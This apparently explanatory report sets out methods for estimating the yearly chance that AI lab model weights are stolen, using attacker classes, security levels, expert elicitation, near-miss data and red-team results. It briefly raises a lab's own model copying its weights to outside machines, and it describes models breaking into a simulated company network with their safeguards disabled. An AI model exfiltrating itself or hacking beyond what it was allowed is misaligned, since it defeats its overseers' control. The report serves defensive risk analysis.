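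Counting warning signs works only for signals that clearly indicate higher or lower risk, which rules out the size of a security budget. To turn the count into a probability, the analyst needs a baseline and a single number for how much each extra warning sign multiplies the odds. Both would have to come from other companies or from experts.

Equal weights work worst when one signal matters far more than the others. If one of the ten signals had a weight of 3 and the other nine had 0.3, the simple count's correlation with the true score would drop to 0.58. Theft of model weights may well be such a case. A lab where hundreds of people can copy the model weights without approval might be at high risk even if it patches quickly and has no leaked passwords, but a count would show only one warning sign out of ten.

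## Estimating the chance of weight theft from its attack paths

There have been too few nuclear accidents to estimate their risk by counting them, so engineers list the sequences of failures that could cause one, estimate the chance of each step, and combine the results. An analyst can estimate the risk of weight theft the same way. An attack path is a sequence of steps that ends with the attacker holding a copy of the model weights. The analyst estimates how often attackers attempt such paths and how often they complete them. This requires estimating several unknown numbers instead of one, but there is evidence about some of the steps even where nobody has completed a theft.

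### Attempts and successes

The calculation needs two numbers for each attacker class $c$: how many attempts it makes on a lab in a year, $\lambda_c$, and the chance that an attempt ends in theft, $p_c$. The chance of at least one theft in the year is then

$$P = 1 - \exp\left(-\sum_c \lambda_c\, p_c\right)$$

Each product $\lambda_c p_c$ is the expected number of thefts from class $c$ in a year, and $m$ is the sum of these products. If attempts come at random times and don't affect one another, the chance of no thefts in the year is $e^{-m}$, so the chance of at least one is $1 - e^{-m}$.

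| Attacker class | Attempts a year (invented) | Chance of success (invented) | Expected thefts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 0.5 | 20% | 0.10 |
| Criminals | 2 | 1% | 0.02 |
| Insiders | Not separated | Not separated | 0.03 (invented) |
| Total | | | 0.15 |

The total rate of 0.15 successful thefts a year gives a yearly chance of 1 − $e^{-0.15}$, or about 14%. None of the inputs comes from data. The table lists only a rate of successful thefts for insiders, because separating attempts from successes makes little sense for an employee who can already open the files.

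States account for two-thirds of the expected thefts, so the estimated chance of theft depends mostly on them. The estimate is 14% if state campaigns have a 20% chance of success, but it falls to about 7% if that chance is 5% and rises to about 30% if it is 60%. Halving the criminals' chance of success only lowers the estimate to 13%. The number of state campaigns is also uncertain. If it ranges from 0.1 to 2 a year, and their chance of success ranges from 5% to 60%, the estimate ranges from 5% to 71%.

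The estimate depends only on the number of attempts multiplied by their chance of success. Two state campaigns a year, each with a 5% chance of success, would give the same 14% as one campaign every two years with a 20% chance, and an analyst couldn't tell from a record of thefts which was right. A record of failed campaigns might help, since the first case implies 1.9 failures a year and the second 0.4.

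The inputs also have to be consistent with the labs' history. At a rate of 0.15 thefts per lab-year, the chance of no known theft in 24 lab-years would be 3% if every theft came to light, but 34% if three in ten did.

### RAND's attacker classes

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND study (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024), is one source for the success probabilities. It lists 38 attack vectors, distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Some categories cover digital attacks, such as the misuse of stolen credentials. Others cover suppliers, physical access, and human intelligence (recruiting or pressuring people).

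An attack vector made the list if there was evidence of its use in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that had never become public. The last rule matters for state attacks, where a list based only on published incidents would be too short.

The study sorts attackers into five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation. Experts then judged how likely an operation of each class was to succeed with each attack vector. The last two columns below give the number of lowest and highest scores in the study's table.

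| Class | Approximate resources for one operation | Vectors with a chance of at most 20% | Vectors with a chance above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | 28 | 0 |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | 23 | 0 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million, or one insider with access | 9 | 2 |
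| OC4, standard state operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | 1 | 9 |
| OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | 0 | 20 |

A state can expect to succeed with many attack vectors that would usually fail for a criminal group. Nine vectors have the lowest score for OC1, OC2 and OC3 but a higher score for at least one state class. The study's text puts this number at eight, and its summary puts it at about a dozen. The formula therefore needs a separate estimate for each class, because an average success rate across all attackers would not describe any of them.

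OC3 is hard to use here because it combines outside criminals with insiders. Nevo and colleagues grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment, but the two may not succeed equally often. Each score also describes whichever member of the class is best at that attack, so one OC3 score may reflect a crime syndicate and another a disgruntled researcher. An analyst has to separate outsiders from insiders before using the scores, since the defences against them only partly overlap.

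None of the five classes covers a lab's own AI models. After the break-ins of 2026, an analyst might want to add a term for the chance that a model copies its own weights to outside machines, but RAND's scores don't help estimate that chance.

### What a feasibility score measures

It would be easy to copy RAND's scores into the formula as success probabilities, but they answer a different question. A success in the study is a step that helps the attacker steal the weights, whether or not the theft is ever completed. Suppose an analyst took the 28 vectors with the lowest score for amateurs, gave each a 10% chance, and treated them as independent routes to the weights. The chance that at least one would work is

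$$1 - 0.9^{28} \approx 95\%$$

An amateur with $1,000 would then almost always get a copy of the model, which nobody believes.

The experts also judged attacks on an average technology company with commonly available security, rather than on a frontier AI lab. For a vector aimed at a particular defence, they assumed that the company had that defence. A well-protected lab should do better than the scores suggest.

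The scores are coarse at the low end, where precision matters most. A score of 1 covers every chance up to 20%, so it fits both the made-up 1% for criminals in the example and a chance of 15%. Using 15% would raise the yearly risk in the example from 14% to 35%.

Each score also includes the attacker's willingness to go ahead, given the cost and the risk of being caught. The number of attempts in the formula already reflects attackers' reluctance, so multiplying it by the score would count some of that reluctance twice and underestimate the chance of theft.

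RAND also mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret, which matters for comparisons between countries. It warns that labs will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services act against companies located there.

### How the experts arrived at the scores

Most of the 32 people interviewed for the study covered only a minority of the attack vectors. Some gave scores, while others gave ranges or comments. In later rounds, the researchers showed them tentative scores and asked for corrections, especially where they disagreed. The experts then debated in person at workshops. The published score is the researchers' judgement of where opinion centred, and can't be recalculated from the answers.

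The researchers overruled experts whose claims conflicted with known cases, for example when an expert called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out. This is sensible, but public cases can rarely correct the opposite mistake of calling an attack feasible for attackers who can't carry it out. If an attack has never come to light, it might be too hard for anyone, or its victims might not have noticed it.

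Experts agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two state classes, and more about ordinary digital attacks than about physical access, suppliers and human intelligence. In the invented example, states account for two-thirds of the risk, so experts disagree most about the largest part of the estimate.

The scores also describe what was feasible in 2024, more than two years ago. The study marked several attack vectors, including all the AI-specific ones, as likely to change very rapidly. AI may since have moved some attackers into a higher class. For example, Cathedral's testers got into Anthropic's systems only after they started using AI agents.

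In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model, but did not replace the scores for weights. They identified 44 attack vectors, collected yes-or-no answers from 20 experts, and converted the answers to a five-point scale. A high score on this scale means that many experts thought an attack was feasible, not that it would usually work. All 20 experts could consider an attack feasible and still expect it to fail nine times in ten.

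### How often anyone tries

RAND's study gives no attempt rates. It reports that experts disagreed even more about how often attackers use each method, and who uses it, than about what is feasible. The nearest figure is its estimate that the top cyber-capable nations can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year across all targets. It also cites a press report that US spy agencies ran 231 cyber operations in 2011.

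To apply such totals to one lab, an analyst has to guess what share of the operations target it. If states ran 100 such operations a year and aimed one in 200 at a particular lab, the lab would face the 0.5 campaigns a year used in the example. A share of one in 1,000 would give 0.1, and one in 50 would give 2. The study gives no basis for choosing among these shares, and changing the share alone moves the yearly risk from about 7% to 36%.

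Dividing a state's budget by the full cost of an attack would underestimate how often states attempt one. States can reuse the tools and infrastructure they build, so, as RAND points out, one more operation costs them far less than the first did.

Counting known attempts would also give too low a number. Many national security experts told the researchers that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Intelligence agencies may know better how often states target AI labs, but an outside analyst would have only what the agencies chose to release.

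### Security levels

Security signals affect the calculation mainly through the success probabilities. RAND's broadest summary of a lab's defences is a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to the attacker class with the same number. For example, a lab at SL3 can probably stop crime syndicates and insiders. The top two levels are defined more cautiously. An SL4 system can probably stop most standard state operations, while SL5 requires only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority ones.

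For each level, the study lists the minimum security measures an organisation would need. SL2 mostly means applying ordinary good practice everywhere. SL3 adds a programme to detect insider threats and tight control over the software through which staff use the weights. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable attackers, and that developing the necessary measures might take about five years.

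RAND generally assigned a defence to the lowest security level at which the matching attacker class had more than a 20% chance of succeeding with the attack it counters. A lab could therefore meet the requirements for SL3 and still lack a defence against an attack that an OC3 group has a 15% chance of succeeding with. Each level is a goal with a list of measures, and RAND says the lists are neither a standard nor a test of compliance.

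To use the levels in the formula, an analyst has to supply the probabilities. The probabilities below are invented, and the attempts are the same as before.

| Lab's level | State success | Criminal success | Insider thefts a year | Yearly chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 60% | 5% | 0.06 | 37% |
| SL3 | 20% | 1% | 0.03 | 14% |
| SL4 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.01 | 4% |

If an analyst could tell only that a lab was at SL2 or SL3, these inputs would put its yearly risk between 14% and 37%. The definition of SL2 also doesn't consider insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. Two labs at SL2 could therefore differ a great deal in how well they control their own staff.

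### Where single signals enter

A single signal can have a different signal weight for each attacker class:

$$\ln\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = b_c + \sum_j w_{c,j}\,x_j$$

This is the earlier logistic regression with a separate baseline $b_c$ and separate signal weights $w_{c,j}$ for each class. Suppose slow patching multiplies the odds of success by four for criminals and leaves them unchanged for states and insiders. The criminals' chance of success rises from 1% to 3.9%, and the lab's yearly risk rises from 14% to 19%. Multiplying the odds of the lab's *total* yearly risk by four would instead give 39%.

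Some signals in the risk score could be weighted without any breach data. If the risk of insider theft is proportional to the number of people who can copy the model weights, a lab that cuts that number from 200 to 20 lowers its expected insider thefts from 0.03 to 0.003 a year. Its total chance of weight theft falls from 14% to under 12%. The proportionality is an assumption, but people who know how a lab works can use that knowledge to dispute it, which they can't do with a regression coefficient estimated from retailers.

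A few signals help estimate the number of attempts instead. A lab that has just trained the world's most capable model may attract more campaigns than a lab with identical defences whose best model is less capable than one that anyone can download for free.

The 2026 extension of RAND's work gives some reason to expect ordinary security signals to matter. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts considered several attack vectors feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs. Those attacks succeed mainly because of human and process failures at the victim, the kind that signals such as leaked passwords are meant to detect. However, the finding concerns the theft of know-how, which can happen through a conversation, while stealing weights requires moving a very large file.

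### Why multiplying steps can mislead

A theft usually takes several steps. Suppose an attacker has to get into the network, reach the machines that store the weights, and copy them out. If each step succeeds half the time, independent of the others, multiplying gives a 12.5% chance of theft.

That is right only if success at one step says nothing about the next. Suppose instead that half the campaigns come from strong attackers, who succeed at each step 90% of the time, and half from weak attackers, who succeed 10% of the time. Each step still succeeds half the time on average. But the chance of completing all three is

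$$0.5 \times 0.9^3 + 0.5 \times 0.1^3 \approx 36.5\%$$

or nearly three times the first answer. Attackers who get past the first step are mostly strong ones, so they succeed at the second step 82% of the time and at the third 89%. Multiplying is correct if the analyst uses these conditional chances. An expert who is asked only how often attackers manage to copy files out of a network may well give the 50%.

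Alternative routes cause the opposite error. If the same attackers can try two routes, each of which works half the time on average, treating the routes as independent gives a 75% chance that at least one works. The true chance is 59%, because a weak attacker who fails on one route will probably fail on the other too. The estimate from a model with both steps and alternatives could therefore be too high or too low.

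A lab's weaknesses can make the steps of an attack tend to succeed or fail together, just as an attacker's skill can. An overstretched security team may patch slowly, overlook alarms and forget to remove old accounts, and each of these helps the attacker at a different step. Dividing the campaigns by attacker class helps account for skill. To account for the lab's weaknesses too, the analyst must include the shared cause in the model and estimate each step's chance of success twice, once for a lab with an overstretched team and once for a lab without one.

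### Asking experts for numbers

With so little data, most of the inputs have to be expert estimates. Structured expert elicitation is a set of methods for collecting these estimates while limiting common errors, such as overconfidence and deference to the most senior participant.

In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over one or more rounds. A variant called IDEA (for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. For each quantity, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. RAND's procedure was looser. It showed experts a tentative score before asking for objections, which may have favoured that score.

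The analyst still has to combine the experts' estimates. Suppose three experts put a state's chance of success at 1%, 5% and 50%. Their average is 19%, but averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back to a probability gives 7.5%. In the example with 0.5 state campaigns a year, using the second method instead of the first lowers the estimate of the lab's total risk from 13% to 8%.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed a method that gives more influence to experts who have shown they judge uncertainty well. Each expert first answers test questions whose answers the analyst already knows. If an expert gives ten ranges with 90% confidence, about nine should contain the truth. An expert whose ranges contain it only four times is badly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would do that poorly only about once in 7,000 tries. That expert's estimates then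 have almost no influence on the result. Cooke's score also rewards narrow ranges, so experts can't do well by answering "between 0% and 100%" every time.

If the expert who answered 50% was the overconfident one, the average of the other two is 3% and the lab's total risk is about 6%. This makes the choice of test questions important. Questions about insurance claims would identify people who understand ordinary breaches, who may not be the people who understand espionage. The analyst could use questions about old espionage cases, but the experts may already know the answers to the famous ones, and the obscure ones are often secret.

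### SaferAI's template

SaferAI, the nonprofit that rated the labs' safety policies, has published a full procedure for this kind of estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps for estimating how much AI adds to a risk. The analyst chooses scenarios, breaks each into measurable parts, and estimates those parts for a world without AI. The analyst then chooses indicators of AI capability, such as scores on a standard test, and asks experts how each part would change as the scores rise. Finally, a computer simulation combines the estimates.

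The risk from a cyberattack depends on the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The first three are enough for the weight-theft formula. Separating attackers from attempts is useful because they can change for different reasons. A more valuable model may attract more states, while better tools may let each state try more often.

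Murray and colleagues' simulation draws all its values from one expert at a time, which avoids an error that averaging can introduce. Suppose one expert expects two attempts a year with a 5% chance of success, and another expects 0.2 attempts with a 50% chance. Both expect 0.1 thefts a year. Averaging the attempts and the success rates separately gives 1.1 attempts and 27.5%, or about 0.3 thefts a year, three times what either expert expects.

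The procedure also tests whether reviewers are paying attention. The team altered three of the 12 probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was due to check, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. The trial was small, with only one expert and three altered numbers, but the organiser of a panel on weight theft could easily repeat it.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). The scenarios use RAND's attacker classes and range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they estimated the yearly loss in dollars across a whole category of victims. The AI systems of the time increased the expected loss in seven of the nine.

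None of the nine scenarios covers the theft of model weights. The closest is espionage, in which a top-priority state operation steals data from a target such as a defence company. It is also one of the two scenarios in which AI appeared to reduce the risk. The team suspected that this was partly an artefact of how the effect of AI was estimated. Nine human experts estimated it for only one scenario, and language models simulated experts for the rest. In the espionage scenario, the models tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average.

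The human panel's answers support the earlier worry about attempt rates. Experts differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than over chances of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attempts has no upper limit. Data are also scarce, because attackers don't publish their failures and victims can report only what they detect. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

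Adapting the method to a lab would require changing some of its assumptions. For simplicity, the team left out attack paths that nobody has listed. RAND expects that states have methods unknown to the experts it interviewed, so an estimate for weight theft should include an allowance for them. Adding a made-up rate of 0.02 thefts a year would raise the example's total from 14% to 16%.

The method also leaves out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although Murray and colleagues note that better odds could attract more of them. A determined state might instead respond to worse odds by trying more often. If a lab cut that state's chance of success from 20% to 5% and the state tried four times as often, the yearly risk would stay at 14%. If the state attacked a weaker lab instead, the first lab would be safer, but a government worried about theft from any lab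 would gain much less.

Experts needed up to a month of part-time work to complete one model, and few people understand both AI and the relevant kind of attack. A panel on weight theft would need people who also know how states choose targets, and many such people can't discuss what they know.

### Forecasts of thefts that become public

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has China steal the model weights of a leading US lab in early 2027. This shows that informed people consider such a theft plausible, but a scenario describes only one possible course of events, so its date doesn't estimate how likely the theft is.

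A prediction market produces a probability. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens by a deadline, and a price of 4 cents suggests a chance of about 4%. Someone has to decide whether the event happened, so a practical contract might pay if officials or major news outlets attribute a theft of model weights to a named state by the end of the year.

The question resolves "yes" only if the lab notices the theft, somebody makes it public before the deadline, and a credible source says who did it. This is much rarer than theft alone. The theft from NXP took about six years to become public, and F5's announcement named no state, so that announcement alone would not have resolved the question to "yes".

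Suppose that each of six labs has the example's 0.15 expected thefts a year, that a tenth of thefts become public before the deadline, and that half of those are attributed to a state. The expected number of publicly attributed thefts is then

$$6 \times 0.15 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.045$$

which implies a chance of about 4%. A market price of 4 cents would therefore be compatible with a 14% yearly risk at every lab and a 59% chance that at least one of them loses its weights. If 15% of thefts met the conditions instead of 5%, the same price would imply a risk of only about 5% at each lab. A trader can be right about the question while the analyst who reads the price is badly wrong about theft.

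Loose wording can also raise the price, because the question might then count distillation or a leak by a customer, as in Mistral's case. Before using the price to estimate the chance of weight theft, an analyst would have to read the resolution rules and check whether the question covers one lab or all of them.

Low prediction market prices are unreliable even when the rules are clear. If the price implies a 4% chance of an event, a trader who thinks the true chance is 2% can bet against it by paying 96 cents for a contract worth 98 cents on average. The return is about 2% by the deadline, which may be less than a savings account would pay over the same period. With few traders, nobody may bother to correct the price, leaving a twofold error for a lab's risk score.

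## Testing and updating a score when thefts are rare

A trader learns at the deadline whether a bet on the theft of model weights paid off, but one result can't show whether 4 cents, or a 4% chance, was the right price. Either result is possible whether the true chance was 4% or 40%. To check a probability, an analyst has to collect many forecasts and compare them with what happened.

### Scoring a forecast

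The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast $p$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 for a breach and 0 for no breach:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

The log score is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. For both scores, lower is better. Under either one, a forecaster who believes the chance is 2% expects the best score by stating 2%, and so has no reason to exaggerate.

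For the 1,000 imaginary firms from the first section, which had 20 breaches, Version A of the scores gave each of the three risk bands its true breach rate, and Version B gave each band a tenth of its true rate.

| Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.0184 | 0.077 |
| 2% for every firm | 0.0196 | 0.098 |
| Version B | 0.0197 | 0.106 |
| 0% for every firm | 0.0200 | Infinite |

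Version B ranks the firms as well as Version A does, but it scores worse than a forecast that ignores the signals. The Brier scores are close together because most firms have no breach and add almost nothing to the average. Even a forecast of zero for everyone gets a fairly good score. The log score suits weight theft better, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to a theft that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. But one false report of a theft could ruin a good forecaster's log score.

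A calibration plot shows where a score's forecasts are too high or too low. The analyst groups similar forecasts and plots each group's average forecast against its observed breach rate. If the score is calibrated, every point lies near the diagonal. In the high band, 12 breaches among 100 firms are compatible with a true rate of 6% to 20%, which fits Version A's 12% and rules out Version B's 1.2%. In the low band, two breaches among 700 firms are compatible with anything from 0.03% to 1%, so the plot is much less useful there.

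Version A also has an unfair advantage, because its probabilities came from the same 20 breaches. A fair test would compare forecasts saved before the following year began with that year's breaches.

### Telling 2% from 10%

Suppose one analyst gives each of six labs a 2% yearly chance of weight theft and another gives each 10%. The chance of no thefts at any of the six in a year is 89% if the first analyst is right and 53% if the second is. A year without thefts therefore favours the lower forecast by only 1.7 to 1.

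After four years with no known thefts, the likelihood ratio favours the 2% forecast over the 10% forecast by 7.7 to 1. That would be fairly good evidence if every theft were discovered, but if only three in ten are, the ratio drops to 1.8 to 1. A clean record also favours the lower of any two forecasts, so a forecast of zero would outscore both analysts' forecasts until the first known theft. Even one known theft in 24 lab-years would leave the 2% forecast slightly ahead of the 10% forecast.

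Testing whether a lab's annual chance of theft is 2% or 10% takes about 55 independent lab-years of data. That gives an analyst an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rate and at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a 2% rate. Six labs would take about nine years to supply the data, or about 30 years if three in ten thefts are discovered.

One year of data on 12,000 ordinary firms is enough to distinguish a 2% annual breach rate from a 10% rate, because the first would produce about 240 breaches, give or take 30, and the second about 1,200. Pooling firms lets the analyst test whether the signals and their weights give sensible probabilities for ordinary breaches. It doesn't test the labs' baseline, so anyone who publishes a score should state which parts of it have passed a test and on which organizations.

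### How nuclear regulators use near misses

Another way to get more data is to study related events that happen more often than the event of interest. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this for decades. In 1978 a review committee urged it to analyse precursors, which are events that could have led to a serious accident, and the NRC set up a programme to do so after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

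Nuclear plant operators must report certain events, and a contractor screens out about 85% of the reports. For the rest, analysts change a risk model of the plant to match what happened and recalculate the chance of damage to the reactor core, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). The model resembles the attack-path calculation, with equipment failures and human errors in place of an attacker's steps.

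If something set off an emergency, such as a loss of outside power, the analysts calculate the chance that core damage would have followed. If they find only that some equipment wasn't working, they calculate how much this raised the chance of core damage while the fault lasted. A fault is a precursor if it raised that chance by at least one in a million. Either kind of event is a "significant" precursor if the chance, or the increase for a fault, was at least one in a thousand.

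The calculation distinguishes between events that a simple count would treat as equal, such as two losses of outside power at nuclear plants. At the South Texas plant in July 2024, the emergency generators started and the conditional probability of core damage was 4 in a million. At Catawba in 1996, one generator was out for maintenance and a faulty breaker cut off power from another for over two hours. The probability there was 2 in 1,000, or 500 times as high.

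*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes 165 reports from 2024, of which 24 passed the first screening. Nine were classed as precursors, or near misses, and an inspection added a tenth. Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so the trend in the number of near misses may be a very poor guide to the trend in risk.

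### Near misses at the labs

The expected number of weight thefts at labs is roughly the sum of each near miss's chance of ending in one. Together, the three leading labs have about 12 lab-years on record and three publicly known intrusions that reached internal systems: the 2023 OpenAI breach, Hacktron and Cathedral. If each intrusion had a 5% chance of leading to weight theft, the expected number is 0.15, or 1.25% per lab-year. With a 1% chance the rate is 0.25%, and with a 20% chance it is 5%.

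None of those conditional probabilities comes from data, so an analyst would have to get them from experts or from tests that start inside a lab's network. The count of intrusions is also doubtful. Testers carried out two of the three intrusions and did not intend to take the model. Excluding those two lowers the estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%. Any undisclosed intrusions would raise the estimate again.

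Stolen employee credentials are an earlier stage, so each stolen login should get a smaller probability of leading to weight theft. Adding the stages together can count the same risk twice, so the calculation should start from a single stage. Suppose thieves steal 20 working logins, two of those lead to an intrusion, and an intrusion has a 5% chance of leading to weight theft. The two intrusions count as 0.1 expected weight thefts. The 20 logins, each with a 10% chance of leading to an intrusion, also count as 0.1. But adding the two intrusions to the 18 logins that led nowhere, at 0.5% each, gives 0.19.

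A lab can also have a near miss without an attacker. If a broken alarm for bulk copying of model weights triples a 2% yearly theft rate for 90 days, it adds about one percentage point to that year's risk of theft. Eight of the ten nuclear precursors in 2024 were faults of this kind. The public record of incidents at labs includes almost no such faults, because outsiders rarely hear that an alarm was off.

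An important limit of the comparison with reactors is that the NRC's methods are for accidents, since its precursor programme leaves out security-related reports. In a theft, unlike an accident, an attacker may wait until an alarm is broken, or break it. Conditional probabilities that treat the failures as coincidences would therefore be too low.

### When a stand-in misleads

A signal that predicts near misses well can still fail to predict the theft of model weights. Suppose labs with weak login checks have six intrusions a year each and labs with strict checks have one. At the labs with weak checks, amateurs are behind most of the intrusions, and only 1% of all intrusions end in theft. Only capable attackers get past strict checks, and 6% of their intrusions end in theft. The expected number of thefts is then 0.06 a year at either kind of lab. A score fitted to intrusions would give weak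 login checks a signal weight of 1.8 (ln 6), although the correct signal weight for predicting theft is zero.

Using intrusions as a stand-in for thefts also misses thefts that involve no intrusion. Even an accurate count of intrusions never includes an employee who copies files with authorised access.

The insurance studies showed that, even among ordinary incidents, a signal can predict some outcomes better than others. An analyst who uses ordinary incidents as a stand-in for theft can partly check that choice by testing whether the signal also predicts how far intruders get once inside. If it predicts only the number of break-ins, it deserves less weight in an estimate of theft.

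### Security tests as data

Labs can hire testers to attack them, which produces results without waiting for a real attacker. Suppose testers reach the model weights in three of ten exercises. With a uniform (flat) prior, the estimate is

$$\frac{3+1}{10+2} \approx 33\%$$

and the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 61%. If the testers are as good as a state's attackers and states launch 0.5 campaigns a year, as in the attack-path example, the yearly chance of theft by a state is between 5% and 26%. That is a wide range, but it rests on attacks on the lab itself, and few other numbers in the calculation do.

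Testers usually work to a deadline within agreed limits, and can't threaten or bribe staff as a foreign intelligence service might. These restrictions make an exercise easier for the lab than a real attack. Starting the testers inside the network or telling the defenders not to respond makes it harder.

A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had several such features. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a well-defended simulated company network, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

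AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automated protection but nobody watching it, and a set-up error let the models start further inside than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. But a bigger budget or a human guide might have made the models more effective. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team.

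Repeating a test also adds less evidence than running the same number of different tests. With a uniform prior, 12 successes in 12 runs on one network give an interval of 75% to almost 100% for the chance of success on that network. As evidence about networks in general, the 12 runs are closer to a single successful trial, which gives an interval of 16% to 99%. The same is true when a lab repeats one exercise every quarter.

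Test results also depend on the attacker's tools. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos finished a test of breaking into a live network, until a cheap piece of supporting software let other models catch up. An analyst who records a test result should therefore also record the attacker's tools, the starting point, and whether anyone was defending.

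### Old weights and new attackers

The main rating studies use incidents from 2018 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If attackers have changed since then, a score can be out of date even if it was well tested.

AISI's tests suggest that AI models' hacking abilities improved a great deal during 2026. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks that no model could complete a year earlier. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two models had solved Zero Energy, a much harder test that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed in every attempt. According to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026), AISI spent five months developing the test, and its chief executive had expected it to remain unsolved for much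 longer.

A successful run typically cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, both within the $1,000 budget of RAND's amateur class. RAND's 2024 scores for that class now look doubtful, although an amateur would still need a model without working safeguards.

APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (July 2026) reports that newly disclosed software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) rose sharply, while the number with confirmed exploitation or a high predicted chance of it stayed largely flat. Empirical Security, a company that forecasts exploitation, likewise says that disclosures more than tripled in 2026 but exploited vulnerabilities did not keep pace.

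These figures count vulnerabilities, and attackers could use the same number of them against many more victims. They also miss quiet attacks by states. Even so, they are a reason not to multiply a lab's baseline by a large factor based on simulations alone. The evidence better supports widening the range, mainly by raising its upper end.

Drift can change the signal weights as well as the baseline. If AI doubled every attacker's odds of success, the analyst would add 0.7 (ln 2) to the baseline and leave the weights alone. The weight on slow patching should grow if AI helped attackers use known flaws sooner, and shrink if it helped them find flaws that nobody had patched. The results so far don't show which effect is largest at the labs.

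*Counting the costs*, from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, gives an older example of drift. One type of memory error made up about half of the memory-safety flaws Microsoft patched in 2015 but 15% of those it patched in 2022. A signal based on that error would have covered a shrinking share of those flaws.

One remedy is to give older data less weight. If an incident loses half its weight every three years, the roughly 375 incidents in the Marsh McLennan study, spread evenly over 2018 to 2021, count as about 86 in 2026. New incidents then change the score sooner. However, the three-year figure is a judgement, and there are no new thefts at the labs to replace the old data.

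### A score that people can refit

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) shows how developers can maintain a score when they have many events to learn from. It estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a published vulnerability in the next 30 days. The first version was a logistic regression with 16 variables. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, which used 1,477 variables and a more flexible model. The researchers had 6.4 million records of exploitation covering 12,243 vulnerabilities, with each record representing one vulnerability on one day.

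The fourth version of EPSS drew on about 12,000 exploited vulnerabilities a month, according to *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025). A firm that patched every vulnerability with a severity score of 7 or more would have to fix about half of all vulnerabilities to cover 75% of those that attackers used in the next month. If it used EPSS to choose what to patch, it could cover about as many by fixing 6% of all vulnerabilities.

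The current version, EPSS v5, came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that v5 scored 0.633 and v4 scored 0.514 on the same data from May 2026, using a measure of ranking on which random guessing gets about 0.025 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Version 3 had once scored 0.779 on what seems to be the same measure, but on older data, so the lower figures don't show that EPSS got worse. Empirical Security says calibration also improved, but it gives no figure for that.

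An independent test of v4 had far fewer events. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested whether EPSS could identify vulnerabilities that the US government would later add to its catalogue of known exploited ones. They took each score as it stood 30 days after publication and selected the top 5%. Among vulnerabilities published from mid-March to December 2025, the top 5% by EPSS included 16 of the 40 that later entered the catalogue, and the top 5% by the usual severity score included five. Of the 11 from early 2026, EPSS's top 5% included three and the severity score's included four.

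The 2026 result could mean that EPSS had drifted, but three of 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 61%. Which of the two scores ranked higher also depended on how the researchers broke ties. Eleven events were too few to show whether EPSS had drifted, even in a pool of more than 15,000 vulnerabilities.

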